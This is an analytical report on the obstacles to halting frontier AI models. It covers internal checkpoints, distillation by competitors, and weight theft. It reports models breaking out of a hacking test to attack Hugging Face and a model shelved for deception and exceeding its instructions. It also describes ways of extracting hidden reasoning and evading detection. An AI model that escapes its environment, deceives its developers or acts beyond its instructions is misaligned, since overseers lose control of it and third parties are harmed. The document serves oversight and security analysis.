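A developer still has the model after it has cut off every customer and persuaded every cloud company to do the same. Its staff and automated systems may be using the model, and its storage holds the weights. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had never offered to customers broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI shut down the last version it found in that model's family ten days after the alert that started its response. A month earlier, Anthropic had cut off a customer of Fable 5 within five hours of the government's order.

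### What a developer still has after a halt

Training leaves many versions of a model. Engineers save the weights at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of work, and each saved set is a checkpoint that someone can load and run. A 60-day training run that saves every six hours produces 240 checkpoints. The developer can delete most of them, but it will want to keep some to compare or train further.

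Researchers also make variants of a checkpoint. One may become the public product while another answers requests that the product refuses. OpenAI (2026) explained after the July break-in that it had been testing models with reduced refusals to measure their full hacking skills. A variant like that is more dangerous than the product, and customers never see it.

Even a model that is never released to the public may stay in storage, because Anthropic's promise to preserve old weights covers models in significant internal use.

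A halt that covers only customers, or only a named product, misses most of these versions. The US government's June order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had limited that model to about 200 organisations, and Outlook Business reported that early users still had access to it after the shutdown.

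### Did Anthropic's staff keep using Fable 5?

Tech Brew reported that Anthropic's non-American researchers lost access to both models under the June order. On its face, the order let American staff keep using them. Anthropic wrote that it had to disable the models for "all our customers" and was removing access for "all users". The second phrase could include employees, but the company did not say so.

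Anthropic could not check the public's nationality, but it could check its employees', since an employer has to verify their right to work. It could therefore have locked out its foreign staff and left the models running for everyone else. But *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that export rules can also apply when foreign staff reach a model indirectly, such as through an internal tool or an automated agent that sends it requests. A company with hundreds of such tools might find it simpler to switch the model off for everyone.

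Somebody was probably running Fable 5 during the suspension, because Anthropic and government researchers had to test its new classifier before the model returned. They could have done some of this testing with saved conversations, but a safeguard is hard to test thoroughly without the model behind it. It is unknown whether American staff also used Fable 5 for their ordinary work during those 18 days.

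### Work that models do inside the company

Staff often get a new model before customers do. OpenAI gave its employees GPT-6 Astra weeks before the public launch in September 2026. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026. Until a model is released, nearly all its copies are inside the company, and a switch that controls customers' access would not stop them.

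These models do a lot of the developer's own work. In an August 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, and the share has probably risen since. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company compared Astra with its predecessor in a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. Models also help make other models. Astra was the first that OpenAI trained with other models in a significant supervising role, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

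A model withdrawn from customers can still write code, run experiments and supervise the training of its successor inside the company, so its developer may lose the revenue from customers but keep much of the benefit. By contrast, a grounded 737 MAX in Boeing's hangar does no work and costs money to store.

Whether the developer's continued use of the model matters depends on why the model was dangerous. If outsiders were misusing it, as the government feared with Fable 5, limiting access to a few thousand employees removes most of the risk. If the model itself behaves badly, internal use can be worse than public use, because staff may connect it to the company's own computers and run it without the usual safeguards. After the July break-in, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked the systems around them during the same kind of test, and found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions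 and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

Testing a model before staff use it is helpful but can miss problems. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A developer therefore needs a way to stop a model that has already passed its review.

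### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception and exceeded its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A model that can work alone for long periods is especially useful to researchers, but it is also especially hard to supervise if it exceeds its instructions.

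Cancelling the release protected the public better than any recall could, because no customer ever had the model. But a cancellation does not delete the weights or take the model away from staff. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or with users, which suggests that it would restrict a model internally too. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra-class models must pass before internal use. These facts do not show whether employees could still use GPT-6.1 Astra after September.

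OpenAI would have had good reasons to keep the model. Researchers could study why it deceived them and check whether later models did the same. A less comfortable reason is that a model too unreliable to sell may still be better at some research tasks than anything else the staff have.

### Ten days to halt an internal model

OpenAI was more explicit about the model that drove the July break-in, an internal research prototype it never meant to release. The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it.

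The prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, were taking a test of their hacking skills when they got out of the isolated test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for answers. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the response.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff on call investigated unusual activity and advised that the test need not stop |
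| 5 July | Staff found that an internal software server was compromised and took it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed with new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert led staff to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | Staff linked the models to the break-in and blocked the test from running at all |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work with the prototype's family and locked the weights |
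| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff found another checkpoint from the family and shut it down |

Detection was slow, much as with public services. One team had noticed some of the odd behaviour in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. The models were inside Hugging Face's systems about a week before the alert that led OpenAI to act.

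Execution was also slow, which is less common. OpenAI stopped the dangerous test soon after the alert but needed ten days to deal with the whole family. On 23 July staff believed they had finished, but six days later they found another checkpoint. It had little traffic, which is probably why they overlooked it and why it did no known harm.

Public requests pass through a few shared systems, but teams in a research department start their own jobs on their own copies, and no single router sends work to all the copies. The ten days are not a minimum, however, because OpenAI was investigating and rebuilding its systems at the same time, and in a worse emergency it could have disconnected every research machine.

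### Finding every copy

The missed checkpoint shows why a developer should keep a record of its copies before it has to switch a model off. For each checkpoint, the record would have to show where the files are, which models researchers have derived from it, who may load it and which jobs are running it. A list of names would not be enough, because researchers rename variants and a derived model may look like a separate project.

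Encryption can make such a record enforceable. If every stored copy is encrypted, a job needs a key to load the weights, and the company can withhold it. A copy already loaded into memory keeps running until somebody stops the job. In July OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys. It later encrypted Astra's checkpoints as part of its ordinary security.

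### Who can stop the research?

A record is of little use if the person on duty hesitates. On 27 June, staff had to decide whether strange behaviour in a hacking test was dangerous or part of the test, and they let the test continue. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants systems to shut down such activity without waiting for a person.

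The 30-minute rule is sensible because it makes stopping the default. Its weakness is that the company whose research would suffer also decides what counts as a severe alert and when work may resume.

OpenAI has shown that it will accept some disruption to its own work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had critical hacking abilities, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also stopped some of its training for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) described as the first time it had paused aspects of development over safety. According to OpenAI, it held back a large training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Other work continued during these pauses.

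Stopping every model at once would have been harder to justify. After the break-in, OpenAI used its own models to search its infrastructure for weaknesses, and a company that stopped all its models would lose tools it needed to find out what had gone wrong.

### Checking from outside

Willison could tell when Fable 5 stopped responding by sending it "hi" once a minute. No outsider can do that with an internal copy, so the public has to rely on the developer's word or on people the developer lets in.

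OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. That is much better than an investigation by the company alone. But examining an incident at OpenAI's invitation is different from confirming that a model stays off.

An inspector with that task would need to compare the developer's list of copies with what is in storage, and check which computing jobs had requested the keys. Records of what each group of chips was doing would also help, since a large amount of unexplained computing would justify questions. A determined company could still falsify records, although many employees would probably have to know.

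### Rules that reach internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It does not require a developer to be able to halt its internal copies, and it gives the state no power to order a halt.

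The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market. Its preamble excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps to build a commercial successor might not qualify for this exclusion, but a shelved model that staff only study probably would.

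The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, asks for more. Signatories assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The code's security measures include an internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. Signatories must protect a model's weights, even after retiring the model, until they publish or securely delete them. The registry is meant to prevent theft, but OpenAI's staff would also have needed such a record in July.

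The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. If that duty covered internal copies, developers would need most of the controls described above. The bill's reporting rules are narrower, covering only a short list of serious events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, but because it began in a structured test, a company might not have to report a similar incident.

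## Distillation: training another model on the served model's answers

Switching off a model does not stop other models that have already been distilled from its answers. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used the answers to train its own Qwen models.

### From answers to a trained student

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation is disputed when a competitor secretly does it to another developer's model, in breach of the terms of access.

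The distiller needs a student whose weights it holds, usually a model that can already write well. It then chooses prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as fixing faults in software. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones, for example by running the code to see if it works. Finally it trains the student to make the remaining answers likely. If the distiller can see only the teacher's text, the training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

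loss = sum over all examples of −log p(answer | prompt)

p(answer | prompt) is the probability that the student would write the teacher's answer given the prompt. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Suppose the teacher's answer has three tokens, to which the student gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30, or about 3.2. Most of it comes from the third token, so training mainly adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely. If its probability rises to 0.6, the loss falls to about 1.4. The distiller repeats this over millions of answers without needing the teacher's weights.

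The student learns faster if the service also shows the teacher's token probabilities. A teacher might give "fever" a 70% chance as the next word and "infection" 25%. These probabilities show that "infection" was a reasonable alternative, which the text alone would not. The distiller can train the student to match all the probabilities. If the service doesn't show them, the distiller could estimate them by asking the same question many times, but would have to pay for every answer.

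Reasoning traces, the written work many models produce before they answer, are even more valuable than the answers alone. The answer to a hard question may be a single number, and the student learns very little from it about how to solve the problem. The trace contains the intermediate steps, including the mistakes the teacher noticed and corrected.

Distillers also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts at a task. Training then makes the student more likely to repeat what scored well. The formula above does not describe this method, because the student learns from its own attempts instead of copying the teacher's text.

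### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through over 16 million exchanges with it. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's campaign included grading tasks and prompts asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

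Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through proxy services, which resell it using large networks of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another took its place. The networks also spread their requests across the cloud companies that sell Claude, where Anthropic may see less of what customers do.

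Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
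|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to how intense each campaign was. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had also told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba carried out 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That count overlaps in time with the one in the table, so the two should not be added together.

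Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer by attaching a fixed instruction to each request. Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same to some people using its models through programming tools.

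A distiller can also get Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from services that people used to reach Claude. MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests to Anthropic that MiniMax set it up to harvest the conversations.

Other American developers have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House committee in a memo of 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google published its own account of the practice that month. Mahmood named xAI as another accuser in testimony to the same committee in April.

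Anthropic's counts deserve some caution, since the company competes with the accused and wants governments to act against them. But it explained that it identified them by comparing network addresses, payment methods and the data attached to requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same accounts on their own services. The exact totals are harder to check than the general finding that the campaigns took place.

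### What 16 million answers cost

Suppose each of the 16 million answers in the February account was 2,000 tokens long and cost $20 per million tokens:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $20 per million = $640,000

That is less than 1% of the cost of developing a leading model from scratch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the price of Fable 5.1 as $50 per million output tokens. Even at that price, the answers would cost only $1.6 million.

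This estimate leaves out the prompts, which customers also pay for. At Fable 5.1's input price of $10 per million tokens, 500-token questions would add only about $80,000 over the whole campaign. But a programming agent may send 50,000 tokens of code and earlier steps with each request, which would add $8 million before any discount for text the service has already processed.

The real campaigns probably involved exchanges much longer than 2,000 tokens. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported in October that Anthropic had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At 2,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total only 0.3 trillion.

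Training the student on the answers is cheap by comparison. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A student with 100 billion weights would need about 2 × 10²² operations to train once on 32 billion tokens. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take roughly 13,000 hours, costing about $27,000 at $2 an hour. Training the student on its own graded attempts costs much more, because the student must generate them first.

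The $640,000 estimate's largest omission is the cost of developing the student model, the one trained on the answers. The companies Anthropic accused had already built capable models, so $640,000 would pay for improving models that had cost them far more to develop. On the other hand, a distiller that uses stolen credit cards pays less than the list price, and one that forwards its own customers' requests may pass the bill on to them.

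This arithmetic bears on whether limits on chip sales can hold China back. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) warns that distillation could weaken those limits, because it lets Chinese developers draw on abilities that American companies have paid to develop. Anthropic argues instead that the limits matter more, because extraction at this scale also requires advanced chips. Both could be right, since distillation reduces the computing a company needs to catch up but still leaves it needing plenty for the student's original training and any reinforcement learning afterwards.

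### How much ability passes to the student

In January 2025, DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1, its reasoning model. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a student model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the 32-billion-weight student was about nine points behind R1. A good student therefore came fairly close to its teacher with a twentieth as many examples as there were exchanges in Anthropic's February account, but a small student could not learn nearly as much. DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, though, whereas an outside distiller has to extract it.

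Anthropic has measured how much access to a model's full reasoning helps a student model trained on it. According to Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. With only summaries of the reasoning, the score was 71.8%, or about 43 fewer faults repaired. Hiding the full reasoning evidently makes the student worse, but a student that can repair more than 70% of the faults is still very useful. The comparison does not show how much the student gained from distillation overall, which depends on its score before training.

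Anthropic also reports that students can improve substantially with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It found that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about either subject. The company attributes this to the student learning general reasoning, which it can apply to other tasks. The September report gives no figures for these findings, so they are weaker evidence than the SWE-bench scores.

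Distillation can copy the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The distiller does not get the classifiers that screen the teacher's conversations, and can discard the teacher's own refusals before training. The distiller could add its own safeguards, but would decide how strong to make them.

It is much harder to say how far distillation explains the progress of Chinese AI companies. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, called this the core question when Anthropic published its February account. Three US agencies claimed in September that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the public disclosures do not measure distillation's role in the wider industry. Counts of exchanges show how hard the companies tried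 to get Claude's answers, but not how good Qwen or Kimi would have been without them.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, apparently thought distillation was very valuable. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

### Detecting distillers and hiding the reasoning

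A single request from a distiller can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of ordinary customers might write something similar. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so it can close them together.

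Distillers have often continued through other accounts after theirs were closed. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. Anthropic has since become faster at banning accounts. By October it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after the extraction of answers began, according to Wallstreetcn.

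Anthropic also uses classifiers to block individual requests that try to extract the model's reasoning. It says they wrongly block under 0.1% of harmless requests. On a service with 100 million harmless requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 blocked by mistake.

Anthropic tries to hide Claude's reasoning from distillers, who keep looking for ways to recover it. Claude gives customers a summary and returns the full trace only in encrypted form. A customer's software sends the encrypted trace back with the next message so Claude can continue from its earlier work. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these traces and got Claude to turn them back into readable text in new conversations. Others asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

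Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's defence against these tricks. When software sends back an encrypted trace, the service checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model produced it. If anything has changed, the service returns an error, or drops the trace if the developer has chosen that option. On Fable 5.1 and several cheaper models, the check applies only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all customers, including those who use the models through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Some honest developers have had to rewrite their software because shortening a long conversation by editing its earlier messages now triggers the same error.

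Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Anthropic calls the evidence early and can measure only the extraction it detects, so any undetected distillation would make the defences look more effective than they are.

The remaining 1 to 10% could also be enough. If the same percentages applied to the number of exchanges, a campaign of Alibaba's size would still yield 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges, and DeepSeek's student models needed only 800,000 examples.

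### Altered answers and identity checks

A developer can also change the answers it gives suspected distillers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model altered its answers to these users without telling them. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their tests of the model (WinBuzzer, 2026). The safeguard may also have covered more than distillation, since the model's documentation described safeguards "related to frontier LLM development" (Interconnects, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*).

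Anthropic apologised within two days of the release, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It promised to send suspected distillation requests openly to Opus 4.8 instead. An open switch is fairer to customers, but it also shows distillers which requests get detected. Opus 4.8 is also a good teacher, as the SWE-bench result shows. Anthropic has not published measurements of how well altered answers work, and the hidden version did not last long enough to provide much evidence.

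Identity checks should make fake accounts more expensive to replace. Anthropic can require customers to prove who they are if it suspects that they are reselling access or working from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who fail. However, these checks do not affect companies that buy transcripts of other people's conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers these purchases much harder to stop than direct extraction.

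Strong defences at one developer can send distillers to another. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its staff judged to have weaker safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic wants other developers to adopt similar defences. It admits that the financial incentives are poor, since distillers pay for their requests and turning them away has cost Anthropic meaningful revenue.

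### What governments have done

The US government has mostly issued warnings. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026) and said the copies can lose the originals' guardrails. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar.

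On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and alleged that Chinese companies had been targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right about the technique, but the general lawfulness of distillation does not answer the American complaint, which is about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

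The United States could go further by putting the companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had not listed them over distillation by October, and that the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on the practice. Listing a company might slow the development of its next model, but it would not stop one that is already running. The government could also cite distillation in court to argue that access to Fable is an export, the question addressed in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

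### What a halt can still prevent

Switching off the teacher model stops anyone from collecting more of its answers. If Anthropic had switched off Claude in July, even the Moonshot customers who were using Claude without knowing it would have lost access. But the distiller keeps the answers it has already saved and can still train a student model on them.

The effect of a halt therefore depends on its timing. Suppose a distiller needs 30 days to collect enough answers and another 60 to train the student. If the developer halts the teacher after three days, the distiller has a tenth of the answers it needs. If the halt comes after 30 days, the distiller has all of them and can finish training the student without the teacher. If it comes after 90 days, the student is already running.

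At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a distiller could have collected almost 9 million answers in the three days before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. A distiller that lost access to one model could also switch to another, and MiniMax has shown that this can take less than a day.

A developer that serves the student model from private servers can shut it off, though a foreign government may be unable to force it to. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can shut the model off. This is a realistic concern because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit as Fable 5, though it may not have learned the skill from Claude.

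A student can fairly be considered a different model, and grounding one type of aircraft does not have to stop the others. By that standard, distillation does not make Claude any harder to halt, and if the problem is a fault in Claude, stopping Claude may be enough. But the halt is less useful when the danger is an ability that the student has learned. Similarly, if a generic version of Vioxx had been on the market when Merck withdrew the drug, patients could have kept buying the generic until regulators dealt with its manufacturers too.

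Defenders also argue that students are weaker than their teachers and arrive later. The evidence mostly supports them. But while a student somewhat weaker than Mythos 5 may be unable to carry out an attack that requires everything Mythos 5 can do, it could still carry out one that a much weaker model could manage.

The delay is valuable in either case because it gives defenders time to repair the software an attacker would target. US officials wanted time for this in June. A halt soon after release could give defenders months, but if it came a year later, they might get no extra time.

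Restricting access from the start protects a model from distillation better than halting it early. By September Anthropic had observed no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use. It may have missed some, but a distiller would have had to go through one of a few hundred known customers instead of opening thousands of fake accounts.

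## Theft of model weights

Distillation produces a different and usually weaker model, but someone who steals the weights has the model itself. The thief can run it on any suitable machines, without the developer's servers, accounts or filters, and can easily copy the files. If somebody had stolen Fable 5's weights before June 2026, the thief could have kept running the model after Anthropic shut it down for every customer.

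The developer might not know that its weights had been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the service keeps working. It could then announce in good faith that it had stopped every copy of the model while a stolen one was still running elsewhere.

A stolen aircraft is a smaller problem than stolen model weights. In May 2003 somebody flew a Boeing 727 out of Luanda, Angola, without permission, and nobody has found it. But people knew immediately that it was gone, and it was only one aircraft, which needed fuel, spare parts and a runway. If a thief had taken one of the 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in March 2019, the grounding would still have stopped the other 386, and the thief could not have copied the stolen one.

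### How long a terabyte takes to copy

The size of a large model gives its developer some protection. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, also called parameters, and each takes up one byte, or eight bits. The files then come to 10¹² bytes, which is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, copying them takes:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

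Copying a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit a second and a little over nine days at 10 megabits a second. Storing each weight in two bytes would double both times.

A language model's ordinary output is tiny compared with its weights. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so a 400-token answer is about 1,600 bytes, and a terabyte holds 625 million such answers. A machine that serves 100 customers at once, at 80 tokens a second each, sends out 32,000 bytes a second and would need almost a year to send a terabyte. A thief who wants the weights sooner has to send data out much faster than usual, which monitoring software can detect and block.

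Anthropic introduced an early version of this defence in May 2025. It said that it limits the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, and blocks suspicious traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. It expects the limits eventually to be so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to copy the weights out before someone noticed.

If transfers are limited to 10 megabits a second and staff respond within a day, a thief would get at most 108 gigabytes, or about 11% of the files. That would be of very little use, because a model generally needs all its layers to produce an answer. Most other stolen data can do harm even when incomplete, as a few pages of a secret document can.

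Experts disagree about how well limits on outgoing data work. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 specialists about protecting weights, including security staff from AI companies and government. Some called the limits extremely useful and said they need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Developers have to move weights between data centres and to cloud companies, so any limit needs exceptions, which a thief may be able to use. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

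### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed five levels of security and defined each by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making little effort |
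| SL3 | Attacks by organised criminals or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, in a handful of operations |

RAND listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone reach a model's weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins. Good protection against one kind does not make up for weak protection against another, and guarding the main copy well does not help if another copy is poorly guarded. Developers therefore have reason to be careful about giving copies to cloud companies and researchers. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number of people authorised to use them to the low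 tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. At that level, the developer would keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model was in production use. A served model is always in production use because it has to answer requests from the internet. Central serving, which lets the developer switch the model off, therefore also makes the weights harder to protect from the most capable states. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for this level, appeared in 2026.

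The protections Anthropic adopted in May 2025, which it calls ASL-3, include more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. They are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document, reports that these protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through a series of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic said that no leading developer, itself included, could meet a standard that covered them.

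This puts Anthropic at roughly SL3, perhaps a little lower for protection against insiders. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach SL4 and protect against insiders, including the chief executive.

Other developers' security levels are harder to determine. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies' actual levels are not public and that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that kept weights there would have trouble reaching even SL2, which requires it to keep them only on servers.

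### Leaked weights and stolen access

RAND counted one definite case, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta had offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers it approved, but a copy soon reached public download sites. The leak is now mainly of historical interest because Meta published later Llama models openly, but it showed that a single recipient can defeat restricted access. The arguable second case was a model from the French developer Mistral that came close to GPT-4's performance. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

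No theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to be publicly known, but this is only mildly reassuring. According to RAND, most hacking campaigns by states and similarly persistent attackers continue for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

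The clearest recent incident involved stolen access to models. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The contractors could access Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed the weights.

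Anthropic's switch worked well in this case because every request the contractors made had to go through a system Anthropic could cut off. The two-week delay was due to slow detection. If the contractors had taken the weights, they would still have had Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had closed the flaw in the same 90 minutes.

### Hacking has become cheaper

RAND's levels depend partly on how many people and how much money an attack requires, and AI is reducing both. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for the models to find, but this one had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing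 it, and gave these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
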